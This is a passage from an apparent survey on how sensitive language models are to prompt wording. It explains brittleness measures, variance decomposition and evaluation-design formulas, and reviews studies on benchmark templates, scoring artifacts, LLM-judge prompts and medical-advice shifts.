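
The model is right in 9 of 16 cases, or 56%. Some of the variation in the grid comes from the questions, since A is easy for this model and D is too hard. The rest comes from different results on the same question. The law of total variance separates the two:

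$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{items}}\big(\text{mean over wordings}\big)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Mean}_{\text{items}}\big(\text{variance over wordings}\big)}_{\text{within items}}.$$

For grades of 0 and 1, the total variance is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, here 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The average variance within questions is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.109, which leaves 0.137 between questions. The share within questions is therefore 44%, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

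The share depends on the questions as well as the model. If we add two questions that the model always gets right and two that it always gets wrong, the share falls from 44% to 22%, even though the model is no more stable on B and C than before. The share also includes random variation, so a model that guessed at random on every question would have a high brittleness score even if wording had no effect on it. By running each wording several times, the tester can split the within-question part into differences between wordings and differences between runs of the same wording.

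### Which measure for which decision

The same grid gives several measures of sensitivity. The values below treat wording 1 as the original.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Original score minus the mean score of the other wordings | 75 − 50 = 25 points | How much accuracy will we lose when users phrase things their own way? |
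| Spread | Best wording's score minus the worst one's | 75 − 25 = 50 points | Can we compare two scores that come from different templates? |
| Worst case | Score of the worst wording | 25% | How bad could it be if we pick an unlucky template for our product? |
| Every-wording accuracy | Share of questions the model gets right in all wordings | 1 of 4 | Can a user rely on the answer however they ask? |
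| Answer consistency | Share of questions with the same result in all wordings | 2 of 4 | Will two people with the same question get the same answer? |
| Ranking agreement | Correlation between the rankings of several models under two wordings | Needs several models | Would we still choose the same model? |

(Safety testers often use the reverse of every-wording accuracy, the union rate, which is the share of items that fail under at least one wording.)

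A model can look robust on one of these measures but not on another. When Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, its average score across all wordings was only 4.3 points below its score on the original wording, yet it answered 15% of the problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

Adding more wordings can widen the spread between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, so a spread from 10 templates isn't comparable with a spread from 100. Worst-case and every-wording accuracy have the same problem, so a report that gives any of these measures should also give the number of wordings.

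Answer consistency depends on what counts as the same result. Question D has four wrong answers in the grid, but each could be different. Brittlebench records only right or wrong, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

The usual measure of ranking agreement is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For $n$ models, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions,

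$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With six models, if two neighbors trade places and nothing else changes, $\rho$ is 0.94.

### Brittlebench as a full case

Brittlebench comes from researchers at Meta, with EPFL and Northeastern University. It works with any text benchmark and makes 15 kinds of edit in four groups:

- *Word-level edits* are typos, deleted common words, extra spaces, and joined or split words.
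- *Padding* puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrasing* changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or, with no set rule, anything.

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC and GPQA (science questions at school and graduate level), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). The table shows each model's original accuracy and the points it lost under the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

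| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
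| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

The headline average drop of up to about 21% matches the padding figure for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. Putting quotation marks around the text halved that model's accuracy. For most of the other models, the worst edit in any group lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Word-level edits lowered accuracy by a similar amount for every model, so model size made little difference. Padding lowered accuracy much more for the open models than for the two commercial ones.

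The GPT-5 row calls for caution because the model ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, which most people would probably not choose for difficult questions. At that setting, it scored lower on the original questions than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It also isn't clear that GPT-5 is more fragile than Claude under word-level edits, because the 95% intervals for their losses overlap. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the interval ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

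A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two close models is enough to count as a change. For edits to spaces around punctuation, the average rank correlation was 0.91, close to the 0.94 that a single swap produces. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, and someone choosing a model under those conditions might well choose a different one.

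Differences between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Among the benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA had the highest shares, at more than half. Romanou and colleagues describe these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, so the shares include run-to-run variation. The shares also depend on the edits, and harsher edits would have raised them.

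Two edits together usually did more harm than one. Pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on the order of the edits. Real messages often have several faults at once, so testing one edit at a time may understate the problem for some users, though few users combine faults as severe as these.

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust. Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers but made 1,454 right answers wrong. It barely reduced the effect of the edits, as typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as scored by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning improved robustness so little.

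### How many wordings and how many repeats

Messing's 2.7% and Brittlebench's "more than half" both refer to MMLU, but Messing compared four sensible versions of the instructions, while Brittlebench included heavy typos. The Brittlebench figure is about individual answers, and Messing's is about the overall score, where gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

The four-question grid can show the difference. Of the 0.109 within questions, 0.043 comes from some wordings being worse overall (wording 4 scored only 25%). The other 0.066 comes from wordings that help on one question and hurt on another. With more questions, this second part averages out of the overall score and the first doesn't. A simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance of a score makes this explicit:

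$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ the number of wordings and $R$ the number of runs of each. Only $V$ reduces the second term.

Suppose a model's accuracy is about 80%, and its scores under different templates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 questions in one template, the standard error is about 3.0 points, nearly all of it from the choice of template. With the same 1,000 questions in each of ten templates, it is about 1.6 points for the same number of calls. A tester who ignores the template would calculate 0.4 points in the first case and greatly understate the uncertainty. Messing found the same problem with LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.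 With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. With fewer comparisons, the intervals were wider and so contained the true value more often.

Repeated runs do much less to improve the precision of the overall score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeated results on the same programming task had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. Even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only about 3% at a correlation of 0.95, and by about 23% at 0.59. On MMLU, Messing found that running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and then on more wordings.

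Repeats are still necessary for measuring run-to-run variation, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per condition. For a single important question, three aren't enough. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend running each wording many times and comparing the two sets of answers by their total variation distance:

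$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ under the two wordings. If a bank's model approves a loan in 90% of runs with one wording and 70% with another, the distance is 0.2. With 20 runs of each wording, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so it could easily be chance. With 100 runs it is about 0.055, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

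The best balance depends on the test, so Messing recommends a small pilot with a few questions, wordings and repeats. The tester estimates each $\sigma^2$ from the pilot and uses the formula to compare designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) teaches the same method under its older name, generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams with human raters. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study the narrower problem of dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats, and obtain tighter intervals when the repeats agree.

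In a pilot on a safety benchmark, the choice of LLM judge mattered far more than the wording of its instructions. Messing projected that three judges with three wordings each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Five wordings and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

### Estimating many wordings from a few runs

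MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them in 100 templates would take 1.4 million calls per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all 100 templates from a small fraction of those calls.

PromptEval borrows a model from educational testing. Each template $i$ has a number $\theta_i$ for how well it works, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the probability of a correct answer is

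$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The tester first runs a random selection of template–question pairs, balanced so that every template and every question appears about equally often. A standard statistical method then fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results. The fitted model predicts the results for the pairs that weren't run, and each template's estimated score combines its real results with these predictions. The fit accounts for question difficulty, so a template isn't penalized for happening to get hard questions. More advanced versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so that the results for one template can help estimate the scores of similar ones.

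The result is a distribution of scores, from which a tester can choose the statistic that suits the decision. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for users without that skill. Unlike the spread, these percentiles don't automatically become more extreme as the tester adds templates. PromptEval could estimate them for 100 MMLU templates with the compute needed to run two templates in full, though the extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

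They also ran the full grid for 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. As with the order of worked examples, a template that worked well for one model generally didn't work well for another.

The basic version of PromptEval assumes that a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every question. It has no term for a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others, so it is useful for estimating scores but not for finding unstable answers.

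*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) offers a simpler method for very small budgets. With 300 calls spread over 100 templates, each template is tested on only three questions, so its raw score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This makes the raw scores look far more scattered than the true ones. Tironi and colleagues assume that the true scores follow a smooth curve, a mixture of Beta distributions, and fit it to the counts. At this budget on MMLU, the average error across the distribution was 3.68 points, against 8.53 for the basic version of PromptEval. Over three benchmarks and several budgets, the error was 46% lower on average. But the version of PromptEval that uses template features was more accurate on one of the benchmarks, and on MMLU with larger budgets.

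Both methods estimate scores only for wordings like those in the tester's pool. If all 100 templates are cleanly written variations on an exam question, the 5th percentile shows how the model scores on a low-scoring exam template. The model may score far lower on a hurried message with typos and missing details.

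## How large the effect is and how much of it comes from scoring

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity is a 76-point difference in accuracy between two formats of the same prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported it for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats. If a prompt labels its fields "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separates them with two vertical bars, the grammar can replace the colons or the bars, capitalize the labels, or number a list of options differently, without changing the words. Each prompt also contained instructions and one or five worked examples.

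Sclar and colleagues sampled 10 formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread was 7.5 points, so the 76-point figure is an extreme case, though several tasks had spreads above 70. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats. To limit the number of model calls, they tested mainly the formats that looked likely to be the best, and then did the same for the worst. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. GPT-3.5's median was slightly lower even though the search covered many more formats, which suggests that it was less sensitive to format than the open models.

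The choice of format also affected comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least 2 points.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied the wording of instructions instead of their layout. GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks, and a human annotator discarded the 10% to 16% that were wrong. Up to 16 open models then answered 100 questions under each version. To measure how well the resulting rankings agreed, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks under all the instructions and finds $S$, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. $W$ is $S$ as a share of the largest value it could have with $m$ instructions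 and $n$ models:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}.$$

$W$ is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 under two instructions and 2, 1, 3 under a third. Their rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, so $S$ is 14 out of a possible 18 and $W$ is 0.78.

On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench Hard benchmark, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. In one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another. Changing a single word, from "excludes" to "lacks", lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% on average and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%.

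Mizrahi and colleagues chose the T0pp example because those two instructions disagreed most, so it isn't typical. With 100 questions, a score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some of the reordering among close models could be chance. Rankings agreed better on the harder tasks, perhaps partly because only those prompts included an example of the expected answer format, although the tasks and the set of models also differed. The scoring program for BIG-bench accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, a rule that Mizrahi and colleagues call "somewhat strict".

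### How scoring can create a difference

Suppose the correct answer to a biology question is option B, photosynthesis. A model outputs "B" under one prompt template and "The process is photosynthesis" under another. A scoring program that accepts only the letter marks the second answer wrong. If the model gets 80% of the questions right under both templates, but gives half of its correct answers in words under the second, its score falls from 80% to 40%. The tester would report a 40-point spread although the model was equally accurate under both.

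Many tests of open models compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and record the highest, without using the written reply. This method can also record the wrong answer. Suppose the model is about to write "The answer is B", so it gives "The" a probability of 97%, "A" 2% and "B" 1%. The program records A. With a template that leads the model to start with a letter, it would have recorded B.

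Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first used the probability method, then had the models write out their answers and an LLM judge decide whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC, the school science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

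Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models. For the last column, human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probability method | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
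| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

A carefully written program can score answers as well as a judge. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used algebra software that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the software or a judge.

This is strong evidence that the probability method exaggerated the differences between templates. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more lenient matching, because the comparison on multiple-choice questions changed two things at once. The models wrote answers instead of having their probabilities read, and a judge graded those answers by meaning. Either way, the written answers are the better guide to what users will see.

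The human grades also show more instability than the average scores do. Over all six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions had the same result under every template, so for about a quarter of them, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The averages changed less because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the human grades as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness.

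Another objection is that some test prompts don't fully specify the task. For example, a prompt that contains only a film review and the word "Sentiment:" doesn't specify whether the answer should be "positive", "good" or "four stars". *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts, many of which go back to the original GPT-3 paper, with prompts that include full instructions. Across ten models and seven tasks, full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation between prompt variants. Missing instructions can't explain everything that Sclar and colleagues found, since their prompts contained both instructions and examples.

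### Rewording the questions and keeping the template

Hua and colleagues varied the templates, which can change the form of a model's reply. Kostić and colleagues reworded only the test questions, which made the form of the replies less likely to change. Rigid matching is therefore a poor explanation for the 7.72-point drop that synonyms caused in their 23 models' MMLU scores. The loss of technical terms is a likelier cause.

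Kostić and colleagues' results on SQuAD, a reading test, allow a more direct check of the scoring objection. The model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and the rewording did not change the answer. The researchers scored the same replies by exact match, by word overlap (F1) and by similarity in meaning. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered the exact-match score by 4.2 points, F1 by 3.4 and the meaning score by 1.8.

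The measured effect more than halved when answers were scored on meaning instead of exact match, but it didn't disappear. Part of the reduction comes from the scale, because the models averaged 92 for meaning and 73 for exact match before any rewording, which left less room for differences in the meaning score.

Changes to sentence structure lowered F1 on SQuAD by 2.7 points, almost as much as synonyms did, so the large gap between the two on MMLU doesn't hold for every task. On AMEGA, where models write free-form answers about medical cases and an LLM scores them, synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 points out of 50 and changes to sentence structure lowered it by 0.54.

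Kostić and colleagues also used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the model rankings before and after rewording. It is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. When the rewording used synonyms, $\tau$ was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. MMLU had the largest drop in scores but the most stable ranking, because nearly all the capable models lost a similar amount. On the other two benchmarks, most models still moved only a little, though GPT-4.1-nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD.

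### LLM judges depend on their own prompts

Grading by meaning makes a score depend on the judge's prompt too. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much that prompt matters on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Six models answered 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under each of 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the request. The prompts told the judge either to check each claim separately or to assess the answer as a whole, and half gave it an expert persona. Each combination came in three wordings.

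| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from surface wording. Two prompts gave the judge an expert persona and asked for a claim-by-claim check, yet they yielded harmful rates of 13.3% and 33.3% for DeepSeek V3. One described the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

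Clear differences between the models persisted across prompts, but closer comparisons were unreliable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, and the average $\tau$ between rankings was 0.89. Zhang also resampled the requests, and in 84% of the samples, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer depended on the prompt.

The type of request mattered even more. For the 100 requests about copyright, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. For someone who cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime, the judge's prompt matters less than the overall figures suggest.

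Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the study can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. The judge graded each answer only once per prompt, so there is no measure of run-to-run variation. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because of the three wordings, the same one gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations.

These results don't contradict those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the correct answer in front of it. Checking whether "photosynthesis" matches an answer key is easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. Other studies of judges also find that sensitivity depends on the decision. Many of them report $\kappa$ (kappa), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

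$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If a judge says "safe" 90% of the time under each of two prompts, chance alone gives 82% agreement. An observed agreement of 90% then yields a $\kappa$ of only 0.44, so a low $\kappa$ doesn't always mean that many verdicts changed.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an average agreement ($\kappa$) of 0.40 across five equivalent prompts for five judge models, compared with 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Agreement was higher on whether an answer followed from its source (0.69) than on the overall quality of an open-ended reply (0.28). The correlation between the judges' scores and human scores changed by at most 0.02 between prompts. A judge's scores can therefore correlate about equally well with human scores under two prompts even when its verdicts on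 individual replies differ.

In that study, stable verdicts didn't guarantee stable rankings. Judges were more consistent about correctness than about open-ended quality, but when they graded four models' answers to SQuAD questions, the average $\tau$ between the resulting rankings was only 0.18. On one set of open-ended conversations, however, the ranking was the same under every prompt. The gap between the models probably affects ranking stability as much as the judge's consistency does.

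*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of wording from run-to-run variation more carefully. It gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and sent each wording twice. It measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judge rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

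Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped them by company when calculating the uncertainty. After this correction, only the effects for coherence and facts clearly exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect. A smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), ran two equivalent prompts 20 times on each of ten questions. The wording changed the majority verdict on several questions, so some of the effect remains after averaging over many runs.

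These findings favor an answer key wherever one exists, and simple choices over rating scales where one doesn't.

### Whether more capable models are less sensitive

Several results suggest that larger models are less sensitive to small prompt changes. Qin and colleagues found that larger and instruction-trained models had lower internal instability, mainly because interactions among a few words were more stable. Interactions among many words were the most unstable, and size and training did little to stabilize them. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance when words were replaced with synonyms. The correlation between model size and performance loss was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA.

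Newer models can also be steadier as judges. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, rewording lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement on factual statements by 1.6 points and another Gemini Flash model's by 10.

Other results point the opposite way. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads in LLaMA-2-70B and in an instruction-trained version of the Falcon model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring only 9.38%. These models are several generations old. More recently, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models' MMLU scores fell more when words were replaced with synonyms (correlation 0.84). They conclude that size doesn't generally make models more robust.

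But small models' scores have less room to fall. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 25.7% before any rewording. Dividing each model's drop in score by its original margin over guessing gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost under synonyms | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
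| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure the larger model did better in two families and about the same in the third. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that size makes models more fragile. The improvement is small, though, given how much the models differ in size.

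The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion for judges too. When Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters rated coherence, agreement between wordings rose with size, from 56% to 58% and 70%. Their agreement with themselves rose faster, from 73% to 78% and 98%. Subtracting the first measure from the second makes the largest model look the most sensitive, with a loss of 27 points compared with 17 for the smallest, although a user would still get the most consistent ratings from the largest model. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn about this problem and don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

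*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and concludes that newer models have the same weakness. Its evidence is the agreement between the two models, which was high for objective tasks and low for summaries. Two models can each be stable and still disagree with each other, so this doesn't establish whether newer models have the weakness.

Much of the conflict may come from the difficulty of the questions. With the same templates, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the sampled ARC questions, but on only 52% of the sampled GPQA questions, which are at graduate level. A more capable model gives fewer borderline answers to the ARC questions, but people may then give it harder work, which brings the borderline answers back. The evidence supports the claim that capability usually reduces sensitivity on a fixed set of questions, but not that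 a capable model will be steady on questions it finds hard.

### How people respond to reworded instructions

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded, so perfect stability may be too high a standard. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten annotators rated 650 items using the same reworded instructions as the models. Their $\kappa$ was 0.80, twice the models' average. The paper also cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered human agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

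In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared people with five open models. Both groups rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it, under ten versions of the instructions. For each version, Li and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers moved from that under the original instruction, where 0 means no change. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, so people seem to be less stable.

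The smallest edit in the offensiveness task, adding the word "or" before the last label, moved the human distribution by 0.31 and the models' by 0.03 to 0.10. That word can hardly have changed anyone's opinion. The human shift probably arose because ten different people answered under each version, whereas each model answered 100 times. The other edits in this task moved the human distribution by similar amounts, between 0.29 and 0.35. The models' shifts varied far more from edit to edit. Reversing the order of the labels moved their distributions by 0.18 to 0.48, and using a finer set of labels moved them by 0.35 to 0.57. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, was the steadiest overall.

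People did respond to some of the changes. Statistical tests showed shifts in their offensiveness ratings when the labels changed or appeared in reverse order, and when the instructions added definitions or asked for a confidence score. An instruction to be careful changed which emotion labels people chose but had little effect on the models. Some of these shifts are reasonable, since someone who can choose from more labels is answering a slightly different question. Both tasks also involve opinion, and people may be much steadier on questions with one right answer.

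## Irrelevant details, long conversations and agent tasks

In use, a question comes with other text, such as a patient's worries, earlier messages in the conversation or the output of a tool. This text is part of the prompt, so it can change the model's answer even when it is irrelevant to the correct answer.

### Irrelevant details in medical questions

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way patients write affects the advice they get. They used 61 fictional cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding conditions specific to one sex. They made nine altered versions of each. Simple rules produced five: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lowercase and all capitals. A language model wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone uncertain,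 or made it "colorful" (more dramatic). Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, answered each version three times at temperature 0.7. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to visit a clinician, or to have something like a lab test.

Answers at this temperature vary between runs even when the prompt is the same. The researchers therefore measured how often the advice changed when a model received the original message again, and subtracted that rate. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home. The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians had given their own answer.

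| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. That range fits the changes in either direction, but the shift toward managing at home averaged about 5 points across all nine edits, and the wrong shifts about 4. Overall accuracy didn't change, presumably because mistakes in the other direction became rarer. Measuring only overall accuracy would therefore have hidden the increase in the more dangerous kind of error, since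 a missed illness is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment.

Spaces and capitals carry no medical information, so those rows are the clearest evidence of a problem. Typos are also realistic, since *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites research that found them in roughly 14% of health searches. The changes of tone are harder to interpret. The colorful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a small model, Llama-3-8B, both wrote them and classified the replies, though the researchers checked its work by hand. A doctor might also reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told MIT News that follow-up work found that models are fragile to changes that don't affect clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also compares how models and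 clinicians respond to such changes.

In a second experiment, with 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven of the edits each lowered accuracy by roughly 7 points. The average loss was 7.6 points in conversations of several turns and 7.5 points when the model read the whole case as one text. These figures don't support the claim by Gourabathina and colleagues that conversation amplifies the problem.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also reports that small edits make medical answers worse, but this evidence is much weaker. The paper tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. The main score fell from 98–99% to about 96% when medical terms changed, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The paper calls this score accuracy in its conclusion, but the formula counts "valid" replies, and it isn't clear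 that a valid reply has to be correct. Some edits also changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

The way a patient frames a question still affects newer models' answers, even when the prompt includes the evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and a positive or negative question, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?". An LLM judge recorded the direction of the evidence as described in each reply. Replies to the positive and negative questions agreed in 72.0% of pairs, while two replies to the same positive question agreed in 76.2%. Framing added only about 4 points of disagreement to the roughly 24 from run-to-run variation.

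Technical and plain language gave almost the same results, perhaps because the model had the same trial summaries in both cases. Real patients also leave out details and may not supply any evidence. Yun and colleagues cite a trial in which models did worse when members of the public used them.

### Repeatable answers that depend on the prompt

A model can also give the same answer every time it runs the same prompt but a different answer when the prompt changes. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics from lung cancer samples and asked each to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline candidates. At temperature 0, each model returned the same 20 genes in all ten runs of a prompt.

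Riasat then compared the lists from two similar prompts, using the Jaccard index. For two lists $A$ and $B$, it is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

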